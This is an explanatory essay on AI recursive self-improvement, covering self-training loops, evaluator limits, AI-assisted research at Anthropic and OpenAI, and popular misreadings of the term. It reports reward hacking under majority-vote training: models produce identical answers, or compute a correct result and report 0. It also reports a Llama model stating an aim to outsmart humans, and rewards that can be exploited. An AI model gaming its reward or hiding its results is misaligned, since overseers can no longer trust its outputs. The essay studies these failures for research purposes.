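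Larger coder models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. On the kinds of task used in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the larger ones continued to improve. Self-set tasks are not always better for training than human ones. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, gained 3.2 points from self-set tasks and 4.5 from human problems.

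The experiment also gives some idea of how recursive the process was. In Absolute Zero, a model that gets better at setting tasks gets better at producing its own training. When the researchers rewarded the Qwen2.5 model only for solving tasks, its average still reached 45.4, so 5.6 points of the 7.0-point gain did not require a reward for setting tasks. The same model set the tasks and learned to solve them, so the task-setter still changed in that run, and the result does not measure the full effect of a better one. The researchers also did not measure whether later improvements of a given size took less work, which is what Sunehag's test requires.

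Python checks the answers but not the reasoning. During training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the reward did not discourage this. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

Reliable checking does not guarantee lasting gains either. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Lin in which a model learned to write code from a reward based on whether its programs worked. Its first-attempt success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. The reward was correct throughout, so the cause must have been the training process.

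### When the model judges its own answers

Interpreters and proof checkers can't settle many questions, so researchers have tried using the model as its own judge. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several answers to a prompt and rates them, and training then makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The same weights produce the answers and the ratings, so both can improve from round to round. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive.

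People may still write the prompts, but the model judges the quality of its own outputs. A model that has wrongly learned that bats are birds will write this and also mark it as correct. Tan and colleagues, whom the survey cites, found that rewards linked to a model's confidence are systematically too high for the mistakes it makes with the highest confidence. Training then makes those mistakes more common.

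Majority voting relies on agreement instead of an explicit rating. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument. If each of N answers is independently right with probability p, the chance that more than half are right is

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for all k above N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. With p = 0.6 and 25 answers, the majority is right about 85% of the time. With p = 0.4, and only one wrong answer to choose from, it is right about 15% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies whatever tendency the model already has on that question.

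In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics answered 16 problems 32 times each. An answer earned 1 if it matched the majority and 0 otherwise. People had written the problems, but the model never saw the correct answers. The researchers trained it separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on.

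On each of the three collections, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On two of them, the results were about as good as when the reward came from the correct answers. On the third, a harder collection called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At 16 problems a step, the model had seen about 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 problems by then, so the decline began before it finished one pass. A run on one of the easier collections also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through its 12,000 problems.

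As accuracy fell, the reward rose to its maximum. The model had begun to write what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. The reward measured only agreement, so when all 32 answers agreed, they all earned the full reward. Ignoring the question was the easiest way to get that agreement. This is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

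Other experiments have ended similarly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply under majority voting for three Qwen models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model calculated correctly that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because every attempt ended in 0. The model could still do the calculations, at least on these problems, but had learned not to report the results.

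Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with the correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. This kept most of the gain.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with about the same peak.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Performance kept improving through three passes, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without using any correct answers.

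The frozen labels came from an earlier version of the same model, but the version in training could not change them, so it could not make 0 correct by answering 0 every time. But fixed labels keep all the original model's mistakes, so they make training stable without making the evaluator more accurate. The result on easy problems shows that self-judgement can last longer without outside answers, although three passes through a third of DAPO is only about 1,100 steps.

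R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also removes the human-written problems. A Challenger and a Solver start from the same base model. The Challenger learns to set problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver learns from them. *LongZero* (2026) distinguishes R-Zero, where verification comes from the Challenger and the Solver, from Absolute Zero, where running code verifies the answers.

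| Loop | Source of the tasks | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The program's own games | The rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python |
| Self-rewarding models | Prompts from outside | The model |
| Majority-vote training | People | The model's most common answer |
| R-Zero | The Challenger | The Challenger and the Solver |

R-Zero comes closest to a loop without outside input, apart from what the base model learned before the loop began and the rules its designers chose. It is still not an output-only loop, because the successor does not simply imitate its predecessor's outputs. One danger is that the Challenger can settle on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn reward, leaving the Solver with nothing new to learn. The survey cites research on self-play that traces stability to controlling what enters the training set and whether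 the reward depends on something real. If either control fails, training usually collapses.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) argues that existing self-training methods often do poorly on general-knowledge questions because they lack varied data and outside tools. It also has a model set its own questions, but it trains an agent that can search for information. The paper reports that such agents match or exceed strong systems trained on curated questions. The search results supply facts that two copies of a model could not produce by questioning each other.

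### How a model can improve without outside help

Accuracy could double before it collapsed, even if majority voting adds no information about the correct answers, because a model can be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues made this difference, the *generation–verification gap*, central to their 2024 account of self-improvement. The gap is how much quality improves when the model uses its own judgement to select among its answers.

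Some problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably but factorises badly could check its own guesses and train on the correct ones. It could also multiply pairs of primes to create new problems with known solutions. It would need no outside signal for this, because the answers follow from arithmetic it can already do. It could not learn the boiling point of a newly made compound by any similar method.

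Voting can exploit a gap even when the model has no separate way to check an answer. Take a test with 100 questions. On 60 of them, the correct answer is the model's most common one, and the model gives it half the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the model gives the correct one only a fifth of the time. The accuracy of a single answer is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%.

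A vote over very many answers would be right on 60 of the 100 questions, so the gap between voting and a single answer is 22 points. Training on the majority answers teaches the model to give its most common answer every time, which raises the accuracy of a single answer to 60% and closes the gap. The model also no longer gives correct answers to the other 40 questions, so another round of voting cannot recover them.

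*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. With a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not the answer is true. The proof covers a single question, but in practice learning to answer one question changes the answers to others, for better or worse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the unlabelled questions of a test, its majority answers became slightly more accurate than the original model's, so the accuracy of the original vote is not an exact limit.

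Huang, Block and colleagues called the broader process *sharpening* in 2024. Training makes the model more likely to give answers that it rates highly but does not reliably produce. A sharpened model can often give its preferred answer on the first try, instead of generating many candidates and choosing among them every time. Sharpening can therefore be a useful improvement even though the ratings contain nothing that the model did not already have.

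Research from 2026 has extended this account. One analysis in the survey treats sampling, self-reward and self-distillation as forms of a single operation on a power distribution. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs or from a better-informed version of itself. A power distribution is the result of raising each probability to the same power and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, squaring and rescaling raises the first to about 66% and lowers the last to about 11%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the operation helps only where the more likely answers tend to be better.

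Zenn and Geiping compared the probability of an answer with its correctness across models, benchmarks and ways of generating text, and found that probability is a usable guide to correctness in some settings but not in others. This may help to explain why Nakamura and colleagues gained nothing by selecting general text with low perplexity, while a similarly simple method, "embarrassingly simple self-distillation", improved a model's code. That model learned from its own samples, without a verifier or a teacher. The researchers changed only how it sampled, by adjusting the randomness and cutting off unlikely tokens.

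That result is consistent with the calculation about perfect imitation, because the changed sampling gave the successor a different distribution to learn from. It also means a loop can improve for a time even though every training example comes from the model and no evaluator rejects any of them. Chen and colleagues say researchers do not yet know where such gains end.

Self-Verified Distillation, another 2026 method, has the model solve questions supplied without answers, check its own solutions and train on those that pass. This also improved results in mathematics, science and coding. The questions are still an outside input, and they determine which abilities the model practises. For the gains to continue, training would have to make the model better at checking as well as at answering, or the gap between the two abilities would close.

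### Schaul's closed system

Sharpening eventually closes the gap between what a model can recognise and what it can produce, and the model then stops improving. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks whether a closed system, which nothing enters or leaves, could avoid this limit. An observer outside the system measures the performance of an agent inside it but cannot pass the result back. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute within the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

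Schaul calls this process recursive self-improvement if performance keeps rising and the agent's outputs return as inputs of a compatible kind. If those outputs are language, he calls it Socratic learning, after Socrates' method of refining ideas in conversation without collecting new observations. His definition of recursive self-improvement centres on a system's own outputs, which gives some support to critics who describe it that way. It does not require the agent to become better at improving itself, and Schaul treats agents that can change their own internal workings as a further step.

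He gives three conditions:

- *Feedback* must contain enough information and remain aligned with what the observer wants.
- *Coverage* must be broad enough that the agent continues to meet the kinds of situation that matter to the observer.
- *Capacity*, meaning memory and computing power, must be sufficient.

These conditions can fail separately. A critic that always scores better proofs higher doesn't help if the agent never tries the right approach, and an agent that explores widely will still go wrong if its critic rewards nonsense. Schaul also points out that reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behavior in response to feedback, but not the feedback itself.

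His example is a hypothetical system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The system contains an agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a main collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas, which are smaller results that may help with larger proofs. The agent earns a point only for each verified new proof of a statement in the main collection, so it gains nothing by proving 1 + 1 = 2 in new ways. It can also invent lemmas, prove them and use them in later proofs. Over time it might learn to break difficult problems into smaller ones and prove more of the main collection, until one of its proofs settles the Riemann hypothesis.

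The system is closed in Schaul's sense, but it is not an output-only loop. The proof checker is inside the system but outside the agent's control, so it is part of the agent's environment. The word "closed" can refer to quite different arrangements in Schaul's paper and in the experiments on model collapse.

Schaul claims that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if the three conditions hold. The body of the paper mostly supports the weaker claim that self-improvement will fail without them. The stronger claim depends heavily on the feedback condition, because a critic inside the system can judge claims about the world only if the designers have built in the relevant knowledge. Schaul acknowledges that the mathematical example avoids most of this difficulty, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

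Schaul also says that no current way of training language models meets the feedback condition. Predicting the next token cannot take a model beyond its training data. Human preferences are a good guide to what people want, but asking for them brings in outside input, so the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on those preferences can be part of a closed system, but an agent can exploit it, especially in situations unlike the reward model's training data.

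Schaul proposes having agents play many *language games*. Each game has rules for an interaction in words and gives every player a score at the end, as in a debate or a negotiation. It is easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game than for good reasoning in general. The designers would then need a "meta-critic" to decide which games are useful, which it could do after the agent had played a game for a while. An agent might also invent games for itself. Schaul grants that there is no well-defined score for inventing and choosing games, so this part remains an open problem.

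### The problem of the improving evaluator

Sceptics can build a stronger argument on this open problem than on model collapse. The argument applies even if the system starts with a good evaluator. As the system improves, the remaining differences between its candidates may become too small for the evaluator to detect, while the evaluator's mistakes stay as large as before.

Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's real quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If the real quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of a and the errors have a standard deviation of b, then on average the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

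a² / (a² + b²).

When real quality and the evaluator's errors vary by the same amount, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is about 5 points better than average. If the differences in real quality shrink to a third of the size of the errors, only a tenth of the score advantage is real, so the same candidate is about 1 point better. This example assumes random errors. Training against the evaluator favors outputs that exploit its errors, so the outcome can be worse. Gao and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that when a model trains against a learned reward, true quality at first rises with the score and then falls.

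An evaluator that improves along with the system could keep up, but something has to decide whether each new evaluator is better. If the system decides, it may prefer an evaluator that overrates its work. If a fixed standard decides, that standard has the same problem as a fixed evaluator. On this view, open-ended improvement needs a continuing supply of outside judgement.

The argument is weakest for games and formal mathematics. The rules of Go do not become less accurate as players improve, and Lean will check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the same rules as a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The choice of opponent or theorem has to improve, but a poor choice wastes effort without making a false proof count as true. The argument is much stronger in scientific research, where a judge has to decide whether an idea is original, important and well supported. In SoundnessBench, a test built from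 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models consistently overrated the quality of the proposals.

Several groups have nevertheless begun to improve evaluators along with the systems they judge. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent examples from 2026, including CoSPlay and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The latter still relies on a fixed outside standard, but applies it to the reviewers instead of to every piece of work. Self-Trained Verification goes further by making the verifier the main thing to train. Chen and colleagues leave open whether improving the evaluator solves the problem or only moves it.

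The most encouraging example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and methods, started training runs and decided which changes to keep. After four rounds, it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. During the run, new candidates reached record scores on the system's internal measure without improving on the external target. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. It could detect the problem only because it had an outside result to compare with.

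Such a comparison would miss some failures. Chen and colleagues describe *frame lock-in*, in which a system continues to improve by an accurate measure after the goal has stopped being worth pursuing. For example, a system might keep making a database faster after its users had moved to another product. Measuring speed more accurately would not reveal the mistake. The survey argues that judging a proposed research direction is partly a matter of evaluation, but that deciding which questions to consider comes before any evaluator can begin.

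The survey supports the sceptics' emphasis on evaluators more than a claim of impossibility. The systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the most reliable evaluators. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and they had no common scale for comparing improvement in programs, proofs and essays. Tasks with automatic checks are also easier to study, so researchers may have found more successes there partly because they tried more often.

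The survey's papers came from searches that favor recent and popular topics, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. One person classified the papers and corrected the classifications, and much of the work inside leading AI companies is never made public. These weaknesses matter less for the individual failures the survey describes, which do not depend on how many papers are in each category.

Its definitions affect the conclusion more. Chen and colleagues reserve *open-ended* recursive self-improvement for systems that change both themselves and the standard of improvement, without a fixed outside reference. They classify nearly all the work they surveyed as *bounded self-refinement*, where the standard stays fixed. Authors often use the term more freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies of working self-improvement loops, and 90 of them described their own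 loop or system as recursive self-improvement.

A fixed standard does not prevent recursive gains. A theorem prover that needed less computing in each round for a comparable improvement would meet Sunehag's test for as long as this continued, even though Lean never changed. The sceptics' argument implies a limit on how far a system can go with an imperfect standard, but it does not show that a system must stop at the first round or that every standard is imperfect enough to matter.

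Nobody has yet established the minimum rate of outside information that a loop needs to keep improving, whether it revises text or trains successors. In the Mirror Loop study, which the survey also describes, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. When the researchers added a single verification step in the third round, the revisions began to make progress again. The study tested only text revision.

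## Which kind of loop AI companies are running

AI companies run loops that are judged from outside, and people still make many of the decisions. Models suggest ideas, write code and run experiments, but a change reaches the next model only if it works in tests and staff decide to use it. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was "not there yet".

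### One round of research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a long series of steps that ends when an improvement goes into one of the company's main models. Researchers design the improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behavior during training. OpenAI says a failure at any step can hold up everything else.

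Suppose a company's newest model tends to forget its early instructions during long programming tasks, and a team wants to fix this in the next model. In late 2026, the round might go like this:

| Step | What AI agents do | What the loop takes in | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Read logs of failed tasks and suggest remedies | Self-representation: the logs and the training recipe | The problem, and the choice of remedy |
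| Code | Edit the training program and fix errors | Self-representation: the existing code. Environment: whether the new code runs | Direction and review |
| Experiment | Train two small models, one with the change and one without | Environment: the results of both runs | Computing power |
| Measurement | Compare the two models on unfamiliar tasks | Environment: test results | The tests, and a decision on whether to trust the result |
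| Main training run | Watch the run and diagnose faults | Environment: human text and scores for the model's answers. Own outputs: those answers, and any text from earlier models | The decision to include the change and start the run |
| Release | Help to test the finished model | Environment: reports from staff and users | The decision to release, restrict or withhold it |

The system's own outputs enter only at the main training run. Agents write most of the code, but that code becomes training data only if the company adds it. If an agent writes a faulty training program, the program crashes or the small model does badly in the tests.

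The next round can begin before a new model is released, because staff can use it as soon as it is ready. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic repeats the same small experiment with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much like the sorting program on its test bench. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

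Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not predict how much faster real training would become. The comparison between models is more informative, since newer models speed up the same code much more. But every model starts with the same slow code, whereas a successor in a real loop would have to improve on the faster version it inherited. So the task does not show whether the next improvement takes less work, as Sunehag's test requires.

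Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

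Many research questions have no scoring rule that an agent can use to check its progress after every attempt. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these results do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's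 choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This also suggests that the judge does not simply favor other copies of Claude.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

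OpenAI's data on daily work fit this description. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. They did very little high-level planning, at least by the amount of text they produced. One team has stopped holding its help sessions because so many researchers now ask agents for help with broken experiments.

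The agents need more help as tasks get longer. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome. These may well include some of the hardest tasks to judge, so the success rates may be too high.

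An agent-day is also not equivalent to a day of human research, because an agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that a good researcher would not have started. OpenAI reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but notes that its computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

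METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the main estimate in full in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

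The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

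METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached 1.2 without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

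Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to a note on redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's own team disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

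According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the benchmarks favor tasks with easily verified answers, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR might be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress again.

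Surveys of staff give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size and question framing.

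The measurements bear on Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

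### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra divides progress into two parts, training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half a unit a year. If total progress rises from one unit to two while compute still contributes half, algorithms must contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

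Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from the experiments that test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, discovering improvements three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that about 10 times as much labour may now be needed, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the Slack polls, but those polls are such weak evidence that they add little support.

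Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, derived a lower minimum from the amount of code Anthropic merges. The company's engineers merged about 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as effective, assuming each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

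None of these estimates shows that a given improvement now takes less total work, which is what Sunehag's test measures. If a company makes the same improvement in half the time but uses five times as much computing for its agents, it has sped up without necessarily becoming better at improving its models. To apply the test, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to publish the total labour and computing used for comparable improvements over several model generations.

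Without a growing supply of computing power and staff, acceleration could continue only if research speed grew faster than the amount of research each improvement requires. Suppose the first doubling of a system's research ability takes six months, and each later doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. If every doubling makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the second takes eight months and the third almost eleven, so progress slows. If every doubling makes research three times as fast, the second takes four months and the third less than three. On paper, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 18 months, so some other limit would have to stop the process first.

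Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on this question for METR in July 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's later estimate for Anthropic, because AI can double the pace of research while further acceleration still depends on more computing power and other outside resources.

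### Limits on the loop

Forecasts of a rapid takeoff depend on whether these gains compound. Cotra writes that if they do, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its research. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation could fail if the remaining work is the hardest to automate. But some recent forecasts have been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

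Experiments limit the loop because they take computing power and time. In Cotra's model, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same experiment compute makes discovery only ten times as fast. Agents can think of a thousand changes to a training recipe in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires training enough models to test them. Small trials are cheaper, but they do not always predict what happens in a large model, as Anthropic found in the experiment on supervision.

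In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed, which shows how much OpenAI's teams value it. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other delays.

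Work that people still do by hand may also become a bottleneck. If half of a 20-day project is coding and agents make that half ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days. Even if coding were instant, it would still take 10. Anthropic's staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company added an automated reviewer, also based on Claude. In a test on past incidents, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, leaving the rest for people or other checks to find.

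Anthropic accepts that choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI, but argues that most progress comes from many small steps (scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it) and that brilliant ideas are rare. If so, AI could accelerate research considerably even with mediocre judgement about what to work on. Anthropic also allows that more computing power and data may not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case achieving that would take a new idea.

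Even if agents keep improving, evaluators could become a limit, because a company that can't tell which of two models is better at research has no basis for choosing between them. At Anthropic, Claude judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeed and whether its research suggestions are better than a person's. An independent outcome, such as a training run that crashes, can expose some of Claude's mistakes as a judge, but a poor choice of research direction may go unnoticed for months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

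METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly limit Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Synthetic data in the companies' loops

Model collapse could affect the main training run, where text from earlier models may end up in the training data. The risk depends on how much of this text a company uses, whether it keeps the older data and what it filters out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives this information in its account of AI-assisted research. If the companies add new data to old, as Vu and colleagues think developers generally do, the collapse experiments suggest the damage would be limited.

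*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is unusually open about how Meta trained a model on its own outputs. Meta found that training its largest model on programming examples the model had generated did not help and could even make it worse. Researchers then ran the generated programs, tested them and gave the model the error messages so that it could correct its mistakes. The model still wrote the solutions, but the results of running them now affected which ones it learned from. Leading companies may have changed their practices a great deal since 2024.

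METR's data provide some indirect evidence that Anthropic is not training its models mainly on unfiltered outputs. Such training should have made their benchmark scores stall or fall, as happened when Nakamura and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on its own text, but Anthropic's scores rose faster. Whatever synthetic text the company uses has not stopped its models from improving on these tests. The models could still have a milder form of collapse, because a model can lose rare facts or unusual styles of writing while its average score on programming and mathematics goes up.

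## How popular descriptions change the concept

In 2026, recursive self-improvement became a subject for newspapers, blogs and investors, and many people first read about it in a one-sentence summary. Such summaries mislead mainly when the writer introduces the idea using one sense of a term and draws a conclusion from another. Most of the confusion comes from "training itself", "output", "closed loop" and "self". The resulting mistakes make recursive self-improvement look either impossible or already achieved.

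### "Training itself"

Matt Heusser, a software consultant, begins his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement: Big Lie or Just Wrong?* (September 2026) by observing that photocopying a copy of a copy eventually loses the quality of the original. He traces the term to Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and explains that it then meant "AI training itself" and getting better over time. He asks how a language model could check whether its output is correct without people involved. It could use other tools or generate its own checks, he writes, "but then we have the photocopy problem", which he identifies with model collapse.

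A system that "trains itself" might learn from its own text, or it might rewrite the program that trains its successor. Only learning from its own text resembles making copies of copies. Yudkowsky meant something closer to rewriting the program, since his definition includes self-understanding and self-modification. Heusser mentions Yudkowsky's examples, optimising compilers and a better data structure for a programming task, neither of which involves a program learning by imitating its own results.

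Photocopiers can illustrate both meanings. Copies of copies get worse, but photocopiers themselves got better over the decades because engineers changed the design and compared test prints with the originals. If a machine took over the engineers' work, the blur on a tenth-generation copy would be no evidence about whether it could improve photocopiers.

Heusser's remark about tools goes too far, because the result of running a program that a model wrote is not a copy of the model's text. His case against checks that the model itself writes is better, since a model can make the same mistake in a program and in its test. He is also right that something has to judge the output, and that a developer who gathered web text carelessly would collect a lot of machine writing. He cites an estimate from the news site Axios that AI produces about half of new web content.

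Heusser also accuses AI companies of equivocation, saying they use the term in a modest sense while knowing that the public will imagine something much more dramatic. In his account, people who discuss recursive self-improvement for language models now mean that the AI handles the routine of training by setting the variables, gathering the data and running the process. The complaint is reasonable, but Heusser changes the meaning too. He starts with a system that designs better algorithms and ends with one that copies its own text, and his evidence of collapse concerns only the second system.

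He also argues, without relying on the photocopier, that each generation of models will cost more and improve less. He cites a paper on the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Rising costs could stop a loop even if it has excellent tests. But a limit on transformers would apply only while the successors remained transformers, and Yudkowsky's definition allows a system to replace its basic algorithms.

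Heusser also objects to the word "recursive". In programming, a recursive function calls itself and eventually returns a result, as in his example of a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. He contrasts this with a self-improving system, which just keeps replacing itself. He is right about programming, but in "recursive self-improvement" the word means that the process of improvement works on itself. Such a system would improve its own method as it runs, whereas the Fibonacci function uses the same method for every number.

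The same loose use of "training itself" can also lead to optimism. A Substack essay, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites AlphaZero as proof that the idea can work. AlphaZero trained itself in the sense that it learned from its own games, but its developers wrote the learning procedure and the program did not revise it. The essay correctly identifies the final position of each game as the source of the score. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a system can learn from a score that comes from outside it, but weak evidence that a system can become better at improving itself.

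### "Output"

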